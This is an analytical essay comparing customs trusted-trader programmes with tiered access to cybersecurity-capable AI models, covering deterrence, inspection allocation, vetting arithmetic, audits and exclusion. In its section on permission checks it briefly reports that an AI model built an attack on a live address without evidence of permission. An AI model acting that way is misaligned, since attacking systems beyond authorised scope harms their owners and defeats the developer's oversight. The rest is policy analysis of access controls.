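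A trusted-trader scheme can deter trusted firms from cheating by giving them benefits they would lose if demoted. Suppose a firm still saves 200 by cheating and still faces a 20% chance of detection and a fine of 50. It will comply in the light group if demotion would cost it at least 950, because the fine and the loss would then total at least 1,000, and 20% of 1,000 is 200. But if the agency demotes only one in ten of the firms it catches, the loss must be at least 9,500. Faster lanes and lower risk scores may be worth 950 to a firm but not 9,500. CBP has suspended members inconsistently, which can weaken the threat of demotion in this way.

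In the experiment, 114 students at Purdue University each made 61 choices between complying and cheating, with money at stake. In the version described here, the model predicts no compliance in the light group and full compliance in the heavy group. Students complied 11% of the time in the light group and 63% in the heavy group. Cason and Gangadharan explain the difference between prediction and behavior by supposing that people choose the more profitable option more often than the other, but not always. Field evidence is thinner. They cite work on American pulp and paper mills, where regulators did inspect violators more often for one or two quarters after catching them, and on Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

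Theory also gives reasons for doubt. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and shows that the results may not hold when it doesn't know those costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the same puzzle, in which an agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward (2019) question whether frequent violators should get the extra attention. A regulator that wants the fewest violations should spend its next hour on whichever firm will respond most, which may not be the firm with the worst record.

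Using permanent demotion to deter violations depends on accurate inspections. Greenberg's 1984 model, as described by Cason and Gangadharan, includes a third group that firms can never leave. Adding this group greatly reduces violations as long as inspectors make no mistakes. If they occasionally accuse an innocent firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator is back to inspecting everyone all the time.

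None of this deters somebody who needs to succeed only once. A smuggler who sets up a company to move a single load, or a criminal who joins an access tier to get a single exploit, has no future membership to protect.

### Press's square-root rule

The certifier has to search for people like that. Press showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009) that checking people in proportion to their risk can be surprisingly wasteful. Under that approach, somebody ten times as risky gets ten times the checks.

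Press imagined one offender hidden in a large population. Each person *i* has a known probability *p* of being the offender and receives a share *q* of all checks. The checks are random, as at an airport checkpoint, so the same person may come up again and again. Someone who gets one check in every hundred will wait a hundred checks, on average, for the first. The average number of checks needed to find the offender is therefore

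$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The shares must add up to one, so checking one person more means checking others less. Moving a small share of checks to a person shortens the search by an amount proportional to *p*/*q*². At the best allocation, this amount is the same for everyone, because otherwise moving more checks would shorten the search further. So *q* must be proportional to the square root of *p*. According to Scientific American's *Face Value*, a person nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist should get three times as many screenings.

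Suppose that one of 1,000 firms is an offender, and that 100 of the firms are each nine times as risky as the others. Inspectors who choose firms at random need 1,000 checks on average to find the offender. If they check firms in proportion to risk, they still need 1,000, because they keep returning to the same innocent firms with high scores. If they check in proportion to the square root of risk, they need 800.

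Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, prove the rule again and are stricter about when it applies. There must be exactly one offender, the probabilities must be correct, and the search must be random and ignore the results of earlier checks. An inspector who can list everybody and check each of them once should start with the riskiest and work down, which in the example takes about 300 checks instead of 800. The paper illustrates the choice with a ship carrying 5,000 containers, one of which holds contraband. Customs can open the containers in order of risk if it can put them all on the dock first, but not if it has to decide about each one as it comes off the ship.

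According to Hoogstrate and Klaassen, Meng (2012) argued in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* that an inspector who can make only a limited number of checks should minimise the chance that the offender escapes, not the average time to find them, because the offender may get away. In the simplest such case, with one checkpoint and checks that never miss, the inspector should spend every check on the riskiest people. This concentrates checks even more than the approach Press criticised, and it is easy to exploit because an adversary who can look safe will never be checked.

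The square-root rule fits one common situation, where the same firms pass the same checkpoint for years and the agency wants to find a bad one eventually, but it is not a general law of customs inspection. In that situation, members who are a hundred times safer than other firms should still get a tenth as many checks, and every firm that poses any risk should get some.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen add that people who often pass the checkpoint should face a lower chance of a check each time, because they have more chances to be picked. A large importer might therefore deserve a lower inspection rate per container even if it is no safer than a small one. This assumes that checking a guilty party exposes it, but a firm that hides drugs in one container out of a thousand will pass nearly every inspection.

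### When the benefit is a stronger tool

In all of these models, trusted status changes an offender's chance of getting caught, and in Harrington's it also changes the size of the fine. It never changes how much damage the offender can do. Jackson and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker in the trusted line attempts the same kind of attack as one in the public line, with the same chance of success after screening. That assumption fails for tiered AI access, where trusted status gives an attacker the dangerous capability itself.

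If 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are malicious, vetting that passes 90% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones admits 8,982 honest members and 4 malicious ones. The malicious share falls from 0.2% of applicants to about 0.04% of members, and the developer could fairly call this good vetting.

If these were air travellers in the model above, where screening normally stops 80% of attackers, 4 of the 20 would get through without a trusted line. With a trusted line that halved the screening of members and moved the effort to everyone else, fewer than 2 would get through, so the scheme would make the airport safer.

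With the same vetting, a tier can increase total harm if its benefit is a more capable model. If one malicious person with default access causes one unit of harm, the 20 malicious people cause 20 units before the tier exists. If the unlocked capability makes each malicious member ten times as harmful, the 4 who passed vetting cause 40 units and the 16 who failed still cause 16, so total harm rises from 20 units to 56.

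Tightening the default model for everybody else, much as customs moves its inspectors, would help, but not enough to make up the difference. Even if the 16 rejected applicants could do no harm, the 4 members would still cause 40 units, twice the original total. Customs also has a limit on how much an attacker gains from trust, which does not apply to access to a capability. Where screening stops 80% of attackers, removing it completely makes each one at most five times as likely to get through.

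The tier can still be worthwhile, because honest members also benefit. The extra harm is 36 units and there are 8,982 honest members, so each must produce a benefit worth at least 0.004 units. In general the break-even benefit is

$$b = \frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{f}{h} \times (k-1)$$

where *m* is the malicious share of applicants, *f* and *h* are the shares of malicious and honest applicants who pass, and *k* is how many times more harmful the capability makes a malicious member. If a malicious person with default access does $1 million of damage on average, each honest member has to be worth about $4,000 more to the world with the capability than without it. A professional who uses it to fix a hospital's software could easily clear that. A curious hobbyist might not.

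| Change from the example | Malicious members | Total harm | Break-even benefit per honest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 56 | 0.0040 |
| Vetting passes 5% of malicious applicants | 1 | 29 | 0.0010 |
| Vetting passes only 50% of honest applicants | 4 | 56 | 0.0072 |
| Capability doubles harm | 4 | 24 | 0.0004 |
| Capability multiplies harm by 100 | 4 | 416 | 0.0441 |
| Vetting passes 5% of malicious applicants, harm multiplied by 100 | 1 | 119 | 0.0110 |
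| 200 malicious applicants instead of 20 | 40 | 560, up from 200 | 0.0408 |

Making vetting four times as strict doesn't offset a capability that is ten times as dangerous. A developer that approves a member once and then keeps adding stronger models to the tier moves down this table without changing how it vets members. A more dangerous capability probably also attracts more malicious applicants because there is more to gain, just as Jackson and colleagues found that lighter screening attracts more adversaries, so the rows are not independent.

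The comparison so far has been between the tier and withholding the capability from everyone. The tier looks very good compared with giving the capability to everyone, which would cause 200 units of harm. The right comparison depends on what would happen without the tier. If malicious people will soon get an equivalent model elsewhere, as OpenAI has argued, the 200 units of harm will happen anyway and refusing honest applicants only makes things worse. If the developer has a real lead, the right baseline is the 20 units of harm expected when the capability is withheld.

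Honest members may also reduce harm caused by people who never applied. If attackers outside the scheme cause 1,000 units of harm a year, members' defensive work would have to prevent 3.6% of it to offset the extra 36 units. This is the strongest reason to expect a cybersecurity tier to prevent at least as much harm as it adds, provided that members repair the flaws they find.

### Logs, copies and irreversible harm

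An AI developer has a large advantage over customs because it can log every request and answer and have software check them all. The inspection rate in Harrington's model, 20% in the example, could therefore be 100%. Some checks would still fail because of the dual-use problem. But if the software recognises 30% of malicious sessions and its mistakes are independent, a member who misuses the AI in ten sessions has only about a 3% chance of escaping notice.

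In the example, the tier causes no more harm than default access only if monitoring prevents 90% of the harm that the 4 malicious members could do, cutting it from 40 units to 4. That might be possible for harm that builds up over many sessions, such as a long campaign of break-ins, but when one session is enough, the developer has to block the answer before the member sees it. Afterwards, the developer can still use the log to find out what the member took and warn the likely victims, which customs can rarely do for a container it never opened.

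Misuse also spreads more easily than contraband. A malicious member who obtains a working exploit can use it on thousands of machines or pass it to others with almost no effort, whereas a smuggler has to risk getting caught again for each new container of drugs. The calculation that gave 56 units of harm assumes that people who fail vetting stay without the capability. If one of the 4 malicious members shared everything useful with the 16 rejected applicants, all 20 would be ten times as harmful as they would be without the capability. Total harm would then be 200 units, the same as if the developer had never vetted anybody.

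Harrington's regulator learns about a firm by catching it and then treats it differently in the next period, which works if the first offence is tolerable. Press's searcher minimises the average time to find an offender, which makes sense if the offender does a little damage each day. Neither approach suits a single, irreversible act that does most of its damage at once. Meng's concern with the chance of escape fits that case better. Customs faces this problem too, since CTPAT began with the fear of a weapon in a container. But most of what customs looks for, such as drugs and unpaid duties, does limited damage per shipment, and the agency can learn from a steady supply of failures.

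An average like "ten times as harmful" could mean that every malicious member reliably does ten units of damage, or that one in a thousand does 10,000 and the rest do none. In the first case, a developer would see the damage within months and could tighten its vetting. In the second, with 4 malicious members in each group of 10,000 applicants, it could run the tier for years without seeing a failure, and its clean record would be almost no evidence that the vetting worked. Cyberattacks that steal data or break machines are often closer to the first case, and software makers can patch the flaw afterwards. A pathogen that spreads from person to person is closer to the second.

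## How members are admitted

Vetting that admits 5% of malicious applicants is much more useful than vetting that admits 20%, but no certifier knows its own rate, because a malicious member who hasn't been caught looks just like an honest one. Auditors can still examine what a certifier asks, what it checks for itself, and how soon it grants the benefit, and they have done so for both CTPAT and the EU scheme.

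### Declarations, records and visits

A company applying to CTPAT submits, among other documents, a security profile summarizing how it protects its buildings, containers and staff. A CBP specialist can judge from the profile whether the measures described are adequate, but not whether the company has put them in place.

CBP also checks sources that the firm did not write, such as records of past customs violations and intelligence databases. These can expose a firm that has been in trouble before, but a firm that has smuggled for years without being caught may have a clean record. Only the validation visit lets CBP see whether the firm actually has a fence and checks its seals.

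### Benefits in exchange for a signature

According to GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005), CBP at first gave companies benefits as soon as it received their signed agreements, a practice that began in November 2001, and did not read their security profiles beforehand. Membership grew from about 1,700 companies in January 2003 to 7,312 in November 2004. In February 2004 CBP began to withhold benefits until it had reviewed a company's profile and, for importers, the compliance record. Importers with a bad record had to pass validation before receiving benefits.

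These checks turned few companies away. About 20% of applications had shortcomings that delayed certification, but CBP helped companies improve a poor profile rather than rejecting them for it. That makes sense if the aim is to raise security, since a firm that starts badly can still learn to control its seals. But it is a weak way to screen applicants, because they can revise their descriptions until CBP accepts them.

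CBP had planned to validate every member within three years of certification. By November 2004 it had validated 409 of about 4,200 certified members, though the others were already eligible for benefits. At the rate CBP later used for planning, 20 validations per specialist a year, its 40 specialists would have needed almost five more years to validate the rest, even if nobody else had joined. CBP dropped the target without setting a new one and chose members for validation based on risk.

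For each validation, CBP and the member also negotiated which measures the specialist would examine and which sites to visit. Specialists had no written standard for what a validation must cover, and CBP discouraged them from using a checklist because it did not want to appear to be conducting an audit. When GAO asked for examples, CBP picked six files from its early validations. One concerned a major retailer that imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia, but the validation team had reviewed facilities in Central America. Six files are too few to show how common this was, but CBP probably did not pick its worst work to show GAO.

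CBP objected that GAO put too much weight on validation. It argued that CTPAT was a voluntary partnership and only one of several layers of security. GAO answered that layers help only if each one works. GAO's argument was stronger, because the layers depend on each other. Members get lower risk scores, so when CBP admits the wrong firm, it also becomes less likely to discover the mistake through an inspection.

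### What tiering fixed by 2008

By April 2008, when GAO reported again, CBP had written minimum security criteria for nine of the ten types of member. In its older guidance, CBP told foreign manufacturers to work with their business partners to make sure security measures were in place. The new criteria required "written and verifiable processes" for choosing those partners, which a specialist can ask to see. CBP had also increased the number of specialists from 41 in 2005 to 156, and by the end of 2007 it had validated 79% of its 7,948 certified members.

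With tiering, importers had to wait for the visit before they got the larger benefits. But importers made up only 48% of members. The rest, such as truckers and customs brokers, still got all their benefits at certification, because CBP could not find any more to offer them. Much of their reward came from importers who preferred to hire CTPAT members, which CBP could not ration. Some truckers could also use faster border lanes before a visit.

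The visits remained limited. A specialist spent 4 to 12 hours on site asking questions, touring the premises and reading documents, using an electronic questionnaire that ranged from about 250 to more than 900 lines. The software set every answer to "no" by default, and specialists could skip questions they thought irrelevant. CBP therefore could not tell whether a "no" meant that a security measure was missing or that the specialist had skipped the question.

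Specialists also did not test whether the measures worked, for example by trying to get an unauthorised person into a warehouse. CBP considered such tests impractical, partly because it has no authority over foreign firms. Some members paid for their own security audits, but none of the 11 specialists GAO interviewed used the results. China did not let CBP staff validate suppliers there, so CBP tried using outside validators.

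Follow-up was the weakest part of the process. Two of the three validation reports that CBP gave GAO as typical examples came with letters telling the company that it qualified for Tier 2 or Tier 3, along with a list of things it still had to do, such as obtaining proof that its business partners met the security criteria. The company's new status did not depend on doing them. Specialists did not have to check that problems had been fixed, or revisit the affected site at the next validation.

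A senior CBP official agreed that the agency could do more but said that specialists considered how serious each shortfall was. That approach is reasonable for minor shortfalls, such as a missing form. However, CBP's records lacked 13 of the 27 items that GAO needed to trace members through the process, so GAO could not determine how often firms had received benefits before making required improvements. CBP accepted all of GAO's recommendations, including a policy of following up on those improvements.

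### The European audit of 2023

The European Court of Auditors' review of the EU scheme covered 2019 to 2022. Its auditors visited Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, which they chose by risk. In each country they examined five applications, 15 cases in which customs had managed an existing authorisation, and 30 import declarations by authorised firms. They also sent a survey to every authorised firm in the EU.

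They found the authorisation process generally sound. All five countries had clear procedures, collected suitable information and planned their checks around the applicant's risks. None of the 25 applications revealed a major problem. Some decisions took longer than the 120 days the law allows, but in each case the authority or the applicant had a valid reason for an extension. Danish, Dutch and Spanish officials encouraged firms to talk to them before applying, which sped up the process.

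This is a better result than GAO's, but 25 files is a small sample. If the auditors had drawn them at random from a scheme with serious faults in 11% of its files, they would have had about a one in twenty chance of getting a sample with none. They chose files by risk instead, which should have made faults easier to find. In their survey, which covered only admitted firms, 82% were satisfied with the process.

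A firm cannot become an AEO if it, its managers or the employees who handle its customs affairs have committed serious or repeated infringements of customs or tax rules. EU law does not define "serious or repeated infringements". In Bulgaria, an infringement was serious if it led to a fine above 25,000 leva for a customs offence or 15,000 leva for a tax offence. In the Netherlands, it had to be a crime punishable by at least four years in prison. Denmark, Ireland and Spain had no clear definition and decided case by case. A firm with a 30,000-leva customs fine, about €15,000, would fail in Bulgaria and might pass in the Netherlands. Several customs authorities told the auditors that firms that had probably committed such infringements had in some cases become AEOs because the Commission's guidance was limited.

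A customs authority must also sometimes ask its counterparts in other member states about an applicant's activities there. If a counterpart did not reply within 80 days, the rules treated the applicant as having met the criteria. Authorities in 15 countries left 94 of 1,071 such requests (9%) unanswered. If one request in 50 would have uncovered a disqualifying record, about two of the 94 unanswered requests would have done so. That is few in a scheme with 18,210 authorisations, but a missed deadline would most benefit an applicant with something to hide in that country.

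Firms that got in did not always receive what the law promised them.

| Benefit | Share of surveyed firms that reported it |
|---|---|
| Fewer physical and document checks | 60% |
| Advance notice of a check | 49% |
| Priority when selected for a check | 35% |

One country cut checks on authorised firms by half, while another took their status into account only selectively. Some gave benefits only to firms in certain roles in the supply chain, such as importing or receiving the goods. Of the five countries, only the Netherlands automatically recognised firms that other member states had authorised, and Bulgaria did not recognise them at all. In practice, the countries therefore only partly followed the principle that a decision in one member state counts in all the others.

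New entry criteria, including one on professional competence, took effect in May 2016, and member states had three years to reassess all 14,707 existing authorisations in full. The auditors found that one of the five countries did so for only 40% of its firms. It checked the rest against some of the criteria and let them keep their status. AI developers will face the same task of reassessing existing members whenever they tighten admission for a stronger model. Anthropic avoided this in October by moving Glasswing's members into its top tier without requiring a new approval for current models.

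The authority that had certified a firm also did not hear about it when the firm's branch in another country broke customs or tax rules. Authorised firms still made mistakes. The systems in two of the countries wrongly accepted 7 of 60 declarations that claimed to cover low-value goods but exceeded the €150 limit, although they charged the right duty in each case.

The auditors found almost no basis for judging the programme's performance. Between 9 and 26 member states voluntarily supplied data for each indicator, so no indicator covered the whole EU, and the Commission had set no numerical targets. The auditors still concluded that the programme makes supply chains more secure, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that national authorities mostly follow a sensible procedure.

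### The Commission's reply and the 2025 rule

The European Commission accepted every recommendation, with reservations. In its formal reply, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), it promised further guidance but would not commit to the content of future laws. It said it could monitor whether member states grant benefits but could not grant them itself. It also pointed out that the law sometimes allows customs to withhold a benefit, for instance when advance notice would spoil a check. Some of the disappointed firms in the survey may have encountered such an exception. But the Commission had visited all member states and found that some of them were not clearly granting the benefits.

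The rule that treated silence as approval was the easiest to fix. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/825* (2025) now requires the consulted authority to respond and gives it 80 days to complete the consultation, but does not specify what happens if the authority fails to answer. A European Parliament draft report on the separate, wider customs reform cited the auditors' findings and proposed that customs authorities check each firm's compliance at least every three years. The auditors had found that the five countries already visited firms that often to check security, but not always to check other criteria, such as record-keeping.

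### What the AI checks can establish

OpenAI's process resembles the paperwork stages of CTPAT. In June, OpenAI told applicants that it might ask for details of their organisation, its security skills, their planned defensive work and the account they would use, as well as proof of identity. Applicants also had to accept a policy against breaking into systems without permission or exceeding the permission they had. The June rules mentioned no equivalent of a site visit, but OpenAI now verifies an organisation's security setup before granting access to GPT-6 Cyber.

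A developer admitting an applicant to a cybersecurity tier needs to know who the applicant is, whether the owner of the target system has agreed to the work, and whether the applicant means well. The answer to one of these questions often reveals little about the others.

Automated identity verification usually compares a photograph of an identity document with a live image of the applicant's face. If it works, the developer learns the applicant's real name, which helps it trace misuse and keep out people it has already expelled. It does not stop a criminal with a genuine passport, or someone who passes the check for a fee and then hands over the account. OpenAI reduces the risk of handovers in Red organisations by requiring single sign-on, where staff log in through their employer's system, and multi-factor authentication, where they also give a second proof of identity, such as a code from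 a phone. When an employer closes a departing employee's account, that person's access ends too.

Confirming an applicant's employer also helps establish which systems the applicant may test. A hospital's security team can presumably test the hospital's own systems, but working there does not entitle the team to test a supplier's. OpenAI approves the hospital, but the hospital chooses which staff get access, so OpenAI may know very little about an employee with a grudge.

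A declared purpose is weaker evidence. When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it gave the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The model cannot check whether the user owns the code, and a purpose written on an application form is the same kind of claim. But a reviewer can still notice that a small web-design firm has no obvious reason to attack industrial control systems, and the developer can later compare the stated purpose with the member's requests.

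An attestation, a signed promise to follow the rules, is easy for a liar to sign, but it lets a developer remove a member caught breaking it without arguing about what the rules meant.

| Check | Who the applicant is | Whether the work is authorised | Whether the intent is benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document and live image | Good evidence | None | Very little |
| Confirmed employer, with company login | Good evidence | Some, for the employer's own systems | A little |
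| Public record of reporting flaws | Some, if the record clearly belongs to the applicant | None for a new target | Some |
| Declared purpose | None | A claim to check | A claim to compare with later use |
| Signed attestation | None | None | None, but easier removal |
| Confirmation from the target's owner | Some | Good evidence, within the agreed limits | A little |

The last check is the only one that deals directly with permission, and a developer would have to repeat it. A consultant may have permission to attack a bank's test server this week but not next week. Intent can change even faster, for instance after someone is fired. CBP can rely on occasional visits because a fence it sees on one visit will probably still be there months later. At admission, a developer can establish identity fairly well, but it can establish permission only for the targets it knows about then, and it cannot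 establish intent. Background checks like those for pathogen research add some evidence about intent, mostly by finding people with a bad past.

### Before the strongest tier opens

The case for stricter admission grows with each model. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5% of the time in a test of exploiting known flaws on remote machines, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also raised its rating of the cybersecurity risk from high to critical. A developer should not rely on what applicants write about themselves when the risk is critical.

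The developer should first confirm that the organisation exists and really made the application, using contact details it found independently rather than those on the form. Each user should be identified by name and have a personal login. The developer should also test the organisation's account security, because anyone who takes over a member's account gets the capability without being vetted.

Permission to test a system should come from its owner. An organisation testing its own website can prove that it controls the site by placing a code from the AI developer in the site's settings, a method already used by companies that issue web certificates. If a consultant is doing the testing, the client should confirm the systems, dates and methods directly to the developer. The developer could then limit the model's tools to those systems, which would have stopped GPT-5.5-Cyber from building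 an attack on a live address without evidence of permission. Neither method is perfect. For example, someone who has hijacked a website can also place the code there.

Intent will remain uncertain, but the organisation can make bad intent harder to act on. If a second named employee has to approve each test, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a convincing lie. The second approval adds delay, and may be awkward for a two-person security team during an emergency.

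The customs audits also suggest some administrative rules. If a developer asks a referee or another company about an applicant and gets no reply, it should not grant access. A reviewer's form should distinguish "no" from "not checked". If a reviewer finds something the applicant must fix, the tier should stay closed to that applicant until somebody has confirmed the fix. CBP could at least restore a firm's risk score if it later found that the firm had not made the fix, but a developer cannot take back an exploit that a user has already obtained.

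Honest applicants need help while they wait, especially if they are under attack. Provisional access could safely cover tasks where it would help a malicious user little more than the default model does, because poor vetting would then do little damage. In the earlier example, 20 malicious applicants each cause one unit of harm with default access. If all 20 got provisional access and it made each of them 5% more harmful, total harm would rise by one unit, compared with the 36 units added by admitting only 4 of them to the full tier.

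Analysing malware, writing rules to detect attacks and checking patches are good candidates. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue may be close to the right level on GPT-5.6 Sol, since it barely changed how many advanced requests that model completed. A developer should also measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

Provisional members could also use some dangerous abilities without receiving the dangerous output. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a patch for a published flaw works. The developer could run the exploit against a patched copy of the software on the developer's own closed system and report only whether the attack succeeded. This would not be safe for unpublished flaws, because learning that a flaw exists is useful to an attacker. Only full members should be able to search for unpublished flaws, receive exploit code, or run attacks on live systems.

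Provisional access should also expire on a fixed date unless the developer completes its checks. CBP set no such limit, and in 2004 it had about 3,800 certified members whose security it had never verified.

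## What certification costs and who is left out

A firm that wants trusted status usually has to pay for security equipment and staff time. The Inter-American Development Bank surveyed about 140 certified firms in Latin America on what they had spent, and *Trust No One?* (Carballo, Schaur and Volpe Martincus, 2016) reports the results. Some firms spent less than $5,000 to become certified and others more than $1 million, with a median of $22,500. To stay certified, they spent between $2,000 and $100,000, presumably per year, with a median of $10,000.

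The range is wide because the cost depends on the size of a firm's premises and on how much it has to improve. The survey covered only firms that went ahead with certification, so it left out any that gave up because of the expected cost. A typical firm outside the schemes might therefore have to pay more than these medians.

Official fees are a small part of the burden of certification. Mexico charged about $1,650, and certification there took six months to a year. The United Kingdom charges nothing, but firms typically need 3 to 12 months to prepare an application and then wait 120 days for a decision, according to IOE&IT's *Does my company need AEO status and how do we get it?* (IOE&IT is a British trade institute that sells help with applications, so it has some reason to stress the difficulty.) *Integrating SMEs in Authorized Economic Operator Certification* (2021), Jing and Hsu's study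 of Asia-Pacific economies, found that customs officials in Japan may advise a firm for one or two years before it applies.

### Seventy members per employee

CTPAT's budget comes to about $3,700 per member a year, and GAO reports that it did not change between fiscal 2020 and 2025. The program has about 70 members for each employee. To revalidate every member once in four years, each employee, including headquarters staff, would have to do nearly 18 validations a year. CBP once planned on 20 per specialist, so there is little time left for new applicants or for investigating incidents.

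Japan and China seem to have more staff per certified firm than the United States. Jing and Hsu give 77 certified firms per official for the United States, about 11 for Japan and 3 for China. The comparison is rough because Japanese officials also do other work and the Chinese figure counts only 3,200 firms, leaving out about 30,000 in a lower certified class. If the same 1,000 Chinese officials handle both groups, China has about 33 firms per official.

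An AI developer could vet and monitor 10,000 members for $37 million a year if it spent as much per member as CBP does. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders over six months. Providing that access probably costs OpenAI less than its stated value, but money still seems a weak reason for keeping small applicants out. Finding enough reviewers may be harder, since 10,000 members would need about 140 staff at CBP's ratio of staff to members.

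### Why neutral rules favour large firms

Carballo and colleagues compare certification to buying better production technology. The firm pays a fixed cost once and then saves a little on every shipment. A firm that pays both median costs spends $72,500 over five years, or $14,500 a year. If certification saves $50 per shipment, the firm needs 290 shipments a year to break even. Under the same agency rules, a firm with 5,000 shipments a year saves $250,000, while one with 24 saves $1,200, which is less than its annual cost.

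Small premises cost less to secure. A firm that paid $5,000 to join and $2,000 a year afterwards would break even at 60 shipments a year. But some of the work, such as writing procedures and answering the agency's questions, doesn't shrink in proportion to the firm. A cost of $14,500 is about 0.004% of exports for the average certified exporter in Mexico, which sold $334 million abroad in 2014, but 7% for a firm that exports $200,000 a year.

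The Mexican scheme had just over 400 members in 2014. They were 1.4% of the country's exporters but accounted for 40% of its exports. Fixed costs can't fully explain why the members were so large, because about 97% of them already belonged to an older customs programme that selected firms largely by size. Firms generally qualified for that programme by importing at least $20 million of goods in half a year, or $13 million if they manufactured for export, though customs could approve smaller manufacturers.

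Focusing on large firms is a sensible use of a customs agency's time. The average certified exporter shipped about 45 times as much as the average exporter outside the scheme, so vetting one large firm lets inspectors reduce checks on far more cargo than vetting a small one would. Jing and Hsu report that customs agencies see little gain in certifying small firms, because those firms' trade adds so little to the agencies' performance figures.

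### Small firms in Austria and around the Pacific

Some small firms are certified, but not all of them are independent. Schramm, in *Who benefits most from AEO certification?*, matched Austria's certified firms at the end of 2013 with company records. Of the certified firms, 53% had fewer than 249 employees, but many of these smaller firms were local subsidiaries of much larger groups, with a parent company that could presumably help with the paperwork. The average certified firm had 598 employees, compared with 48 for the average firm in the same lines of business. In transport and logistics the figures were 262 and 22.

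Only seven of the 16 Asia-Pacific economies in one survey could provide the number of small and medium-sized firms they had certified. The table lists those counts alongside each economy's total number of certified importers and exporters.

| Economy | Small and medium-sized firms certified | All certified importers and exporters | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,512 | 2,088 | 72% |
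| Australia | 118 | 325 | 36% |
| Singapore | 45 | 193 | 23% |
| Hong Kong | 11 | 38 | 29% |
| Peru | 3 | 85 | 4% |
| Malaysia | 2 | 70 | 3% |
| Chile | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The shares are only a guide, because Asia-Pacific economies define small and medium-sized firms differently, with upper limits ranging from 20 employees in New Zealand to 1,000 in China. Still, smaller firms can make up most of a scheme, as in Canada, or almost none of it, as in Peru and Malaysia, although they account for over 97% of businesses in the region.

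### Missing benefits and pressure to join

In a letter to the European Commission, BusinessEurope (2021) said that many companies doubted whether the benefits of authorisation justified the cost, partly because the EU had not yet delivered promised simplifications such as self-assessment. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) makes a similar complaint about schemes worldwide. EBC's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO)*, from a European business group in Japan, reports that certification there has in many cases increased paperwork.

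These are lobby groups asking for more benefits. The European Commission cites a study in which a large majority of authorised firms in the EU thought the benefits outweighed the costs. The groups' claims and the study's finding can both be true, because the study asked firms that had stayed in the scheme. Firms that left or never applied are more likely to think the costs outweigh the benefits.

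Benefits are also worth less where ordinary treatment is already good. Widdowson and colleagues write that an earlier Australian scheme, the Accredited Client Program, failed because firms saw too little benefit in it, and that importers already regarded ordinary customs clearance as quite efficient. AI tiers are unlikely to fail for this reason while the default model refuses most advanced security work. For the same reason, a security researcher loses much more by being left out than an Australian importer did.

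Some firms join even when the benefits are poor, because their customers insist. Schramm found that clients often pushed Austrian transport firms to apply and would otherwise take their business elsewhere. Certified companies are reluctant to use uncertified suppliers because doing so might endanger their certification. A small haulier may then have to pay for a voluntary certificate to keep its customers. The same could happen in security consulting if clients start asking whether a consultant has access to the strongest models.

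### What customs agencies have tried

A joint report by the ICC, the World Customs Organization and the World Trade Organization lists what keeps small firms out. According to the ICC's summary, *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) Programmes* (2025), many have never heard of the schemes, find the procedures too complicated, lack staff and money, or doubt that certification pays. Customs agencies often don't have the capacity to help them.

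Roughly speaking, the remedies either make it easier to apply or change the standard. India has run awareness campaigns and relaxed its rules, and the Dominican Republic has simplified its accreditation. Hong Kong has a lower tier for firms that can't yet meet the full requirements, and gives extra benefits to large members for encouraging their small suppliers to apply. IBEF's *WTO hails India's AEO scheme* (2025) reports that the World Trade Organization credits India's changes with significantly increasing small firms' participation. It is harder to tell whether the firms that entered under easier rules were as safe as earlier members, which matters at least as much.

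Jing and Hsu relay two suggestions that would not change the standard. An agency could let an applicant pause, fix a fault and resume, because a firm that fails over something minor may never try again. It could also let small firms show how they would achieve a required result instead of prescribing the method, since a firm with three employees doesn't need a badge system to notice a stranger in its warehouse.

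Widdowson and colleagues suggest giving firms credit for accreditation they already hold with another agency, and letting small exporters ship through a certified agent without becoming certified themselves. The cost of the agent's certification is then spread over many clients, but customs has to rely on the agent to know those clients.

### Who the AI tiers leave out

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules exclude some people from the higher tiers regardless of their record. Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team tier are meant for organisations, so an independent researcher can usually get no further than Blue or Defense. This probably affects researchers who have to prove that a flaw is exploitable before a manufacturer will take it seriously, though it may make little difference to someone who mostly reviews code.

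Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone may use, often fit badly into these categories. A volunteer with no company or security team may maintain code that runs inside thousands of banks and hospitals. Customs can use a firm's size to estimate roughly how much trade its certification will speed up, but the size of a software project's staff is a very poor guide to how many people depend on it.

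Academics may have trouble too, because a university is an organisation but not obviously a business, and Anthropic may reject organisations whose main business is not defensive. A small consultancy on one of Anthropic's smaller team plans can apply only for Defense, and a 17-year-old can't join Blue, however gifted.

Nationality and documents can also exclude applicants. An identity check works only for people whose documents the checking software accepts, which may rule out a refugee with an expired passport. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access. That is a reasonable worry, but an honest researcher under such a government can do nothing about it. The researcher also has no national scheme to join, whereas a foreign manufacturer that can't join the EU's customs scheme can often join one at home and benefit from mutual recognition.

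It is much harder to tell how many eligible applicants the companies refuse, or how long they keep them waiting. Their rules don't give the number of members in Red, Defense or Red Team. Most of the public complaints are about earlier arrangements, under which, for example, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos and defenders faced high refusal rates in August. Developers could publish the number of applications and refusals, and the median waiting time, by type of applicant and country. Jing and Hsu recommend much the same to customs agencies, including a record of why small firms fail.

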